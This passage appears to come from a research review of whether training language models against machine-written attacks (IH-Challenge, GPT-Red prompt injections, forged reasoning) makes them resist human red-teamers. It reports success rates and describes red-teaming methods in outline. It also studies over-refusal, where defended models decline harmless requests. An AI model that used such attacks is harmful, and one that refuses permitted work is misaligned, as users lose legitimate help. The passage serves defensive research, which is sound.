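None of these tasks involves harmful conversation. Guo and colleagues left out jailbreaks because they wanted a short program to decide every case, and a short program cannot judge jailbreaks reliably. They avoided using a language model as the judge because it can make mistakes that the models in training learn to exploit. In one of their examples, a judge declared the attacker the winner even though the assistant had correctly kept its reply in the required format. A leaked PIN does no damage in these exercises, but to guard it the assistant must keep following a rule while a user tries to persuade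 it not to, and that skill also helps against jailbreaks.

Each training exercise runs as follows:

1. The attacker model receives the assistant's rules and the goal of making it break one.
2. It writes a message and tries it on the current version of the assistant. A program reports whether the attack worked, sometimes with a sample reply.
3. It revises the message until it is satisfied or has used up its tries, then submits a final version.
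4. The assistant answers that version several times, and the program scores each answer.
5. Reinforcement learning shifts the assistant towards the answers that kept to the rules.

The attacker had no safety training and did not learn from one exercise to the next. Its attacks still became harder over time because it tested them on an improving assistant. The researchers also instructed it to try several strategies. They mixed in ordinary tasks, such as writing and using tools, to preserve the assistant's other abilities.

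### What 127 people could still break

The human attackers lived in the United States, and their education ranged from high school to a doctorate. They could keep refining their attacks on the system they were testing, and success earned a bounty. In a third version of the test, a second copy of the trained model checked each reply and blocked the attack if it detected a broken rule.

| | GPT-5 Mini | Trained model | Trained model with monitor |
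|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments | 271 | 265 | 268 |
| Assignments with a success | 36.2% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| Attempts that succeeded | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Training cut people's success rate by 68% per assignment and 73% per attempt, even though they tried about 60% more often against the trained model. Successful assignments fell from about 98 to 31. If the assignments were independent, the true difference would probably lie between 18 and 31 percentage points. They were not fully independent, because each person took on ten, but chance is an unlikely explanation for so large a fall. The monitor's extra benefit is less certain because it is based on a drop from 31 successes to 19.

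This is good evidence that robustness learned from a machine can hold against people who adapt. The main limitation is that people attacked the model on the 19 types of task in *IH-Challenge*, which it had already practised. Guo and colleagues also did not test a model that had practised the same tasks with simple conflicting requests in place of the machine attacker's messages. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice with the rules alone.

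Replayed human attacks give some idea of how the model handles less familiar material. The table shows how often it kept to the higher-ranking instruction:

| Source of the human-written test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust, an online game, with the rule in a system message | 86% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, with the rule in a developer message | 76% | 91% |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten conflicts | 82% | 89% |
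| OpenAI red teaming, system against user | 84% | 95% |
| OpenAI red teaming, developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| OpenAI red teaming, system against developer | 86% | 86% |

Tensor Trust involves guarding a password, much like some of the training tasks. The OpenAI conversations are less similar to those tasks, and most results on them improved too. But people had written the attacks against earlier models, so the attackers in these tests could not respond to the training.

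Guo and colleagues also tested the model on difficult conversations about topics such as harassment and crime. With a written safety policy in the system message, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. This suggests training with PINs and banned words can carry over to harmful conversations, provided the assistant has a policy to follow. However, the conversations were fixed, and the human attackers never tried to make the model produce harmful content.

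The trained model still had weaknesses. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against a frozen copy of the model, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually rose. A person with more time might also have done better than these workers, who averaged 52 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, an attacker would need about 173 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 46 at the original rate of 1.5%.

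### The problem of over-refusal

An assistant that refuses everything will resist every attack, whether a person or a model wrote it. Transfer from machine attacks to human ones therefore means little unless the assistant still answers harmless requests. Over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, can look like robustness in any test that contains only attacks.

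Guo and colleagues measured this by leaving out the harmless requests that looked forbidden and training the model on the other three kinds of task:

| Scores out of 100, higher is better | All four kinds of task | Without the harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting attacks | 94.1 | 95.7 |
| Handling harmless requests correctly | 95.0 | 83.1 |
| Safety of replies | 95.7 | 97.4 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 77.3 | 61.3 |

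The second model gained a little robustness by refusing many more requests that it should have fulfilled, so it looks slightly better if judged only on attacks and safety.

The model that people attacked had trained on all four kinds of task, so blanket refusal cannot explain its success. On harmless versions of the *IH-Challenge* tasks, its score rose from 79% to 100%, though it had trained on similar ones. On harmless versions of Tensor Trust, which it had not trained on, its score fell only from 91% to 90%. The training did lower other scores. In general conversation, graders preferred GPT-5 Mini to an older OpenAI model 71% of the time before the training and 66% after it. A separate measure of how well its style suits users fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

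For other defences, over-refusal is harder to rule out. R2D2 scored 6.0 on a test of general conversation, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without adversarial training. That test does not focus on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where over-refusal is most likely.

Some of Scale AI's testers complained about the defended models. One found that a version with circuit breakers could start producing gibberish when asked what doctors do, because the answer mentioned disease. Another wrote of the defences, "as a user, I wouldn't want to use any of them". The survey was optional, and professional attackers often work near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, so these comments cannot show how often ordinary users would have trouble. Still, people broke these models even though the models were cautious. Over-refusal can block crude attacks without stopping someone who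 notices which words trigger it and avoids them.

Developers can build the same check into a human test by giving some participants harmless tasks that resemble the attacks. If training reduces participants' success at both the attacks and the harmless tasks, the assistant has mainly learned to refuse.

### GPT-5.6 and the contest attacks

OpenAI has since trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections written by GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues then tested the model by replaying human attacks from the three-week prompt-injection contest of 2025. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, though the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a successful attack.

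The people who wrote those attacks had never seen GPT-5.6. Claude Opus 4.5 had also resisted nearly all the replayed attacks from this contest, yet people who attacked it directly often succeeded. GPT-5.6 may well be more robust, but a perfect score on old attacks cannot establish that. Wallace and colleagues do not report testing GPT-5.6 against live human attackers.

The machine attacks were harder for GPT-5.6 than the human ones. The researchers kept GPT-Red's most successful attacks out of training, along with some whole types of task. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these held-out attacks, depending on the set. When GPT-Red could revise its attacks against GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, it succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. But GPT-Red had also supplied the training data, so it may miss weaknesses that a person would notice.

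GPT-5.6 also did much better than GPT-5.1 against forged reasoning, resisting 95.9% of these machine-written attacks in one test, compared with 5.2%. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate GPT-Red's contribution, but the improvement on this type of attack is so large that practice with it probably contributed a lot.

### What makes transfer more likely

An attacker's high success rate does not guarantee useful training data, because the attacker may exploit a weakness that people never use. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, TextFooler's attacks fooled a classifier 98% of the time, compared with 87% for direct imitation. But training on TextFooler's attacks lowered accuracy on the next human round, while training on the imitations raised it.

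Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether training against a changing attacker makes defenders more robust. They trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test and revise its messages, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. The last produced the most robust defenders and the fastest improvement, measured by average resistance to direct prompt injections. In their comparison of GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, five of the six collections of such attacks came from attacker models and only Tensor Trust came from people. If the average is based on the same mixture, the advantage of training against a learning attacker may partly reflect familiarity with machine-written attacks.

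The evidence on attack variety is more indirect. R2D2 trained on one kind of attack and remained weak against attacks that worked differently, as one would expect if variety matters. But none of these researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one on narrow and one on varied machine attacks, and then had people attack both.

Making machine attacks more like human ones is the approach with the best controlled evidence, although that evidence comes from classifiers and fixed test sets. Sinha and colleagues kept the generator the same and changed only what it imitated, and the version that learned from human attacks was clearly more useful. Developers could try the same with conversations. Li and colleagues released 537 successful human jailbreaks, containing 2,912 prompts, and suggest using them to train attackers that work over several turns. This would also address a gap in most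 of the experiments, where models were trained on single messages but human attackers could hold a conversation.

None of these published experiments has people attack two models live, one trained on machine-written attacks and the other on human-written ones. *IH-Challenge* could be adapted to do this by training one copy of a model on the machine attacker's messages and another on an equal number from crowdworkers. If people succeeded in 11.7% of assignments against one copy and 18% against the other, researchers would need about 500 assignments per copy, almost twice as many as OpenAI used, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
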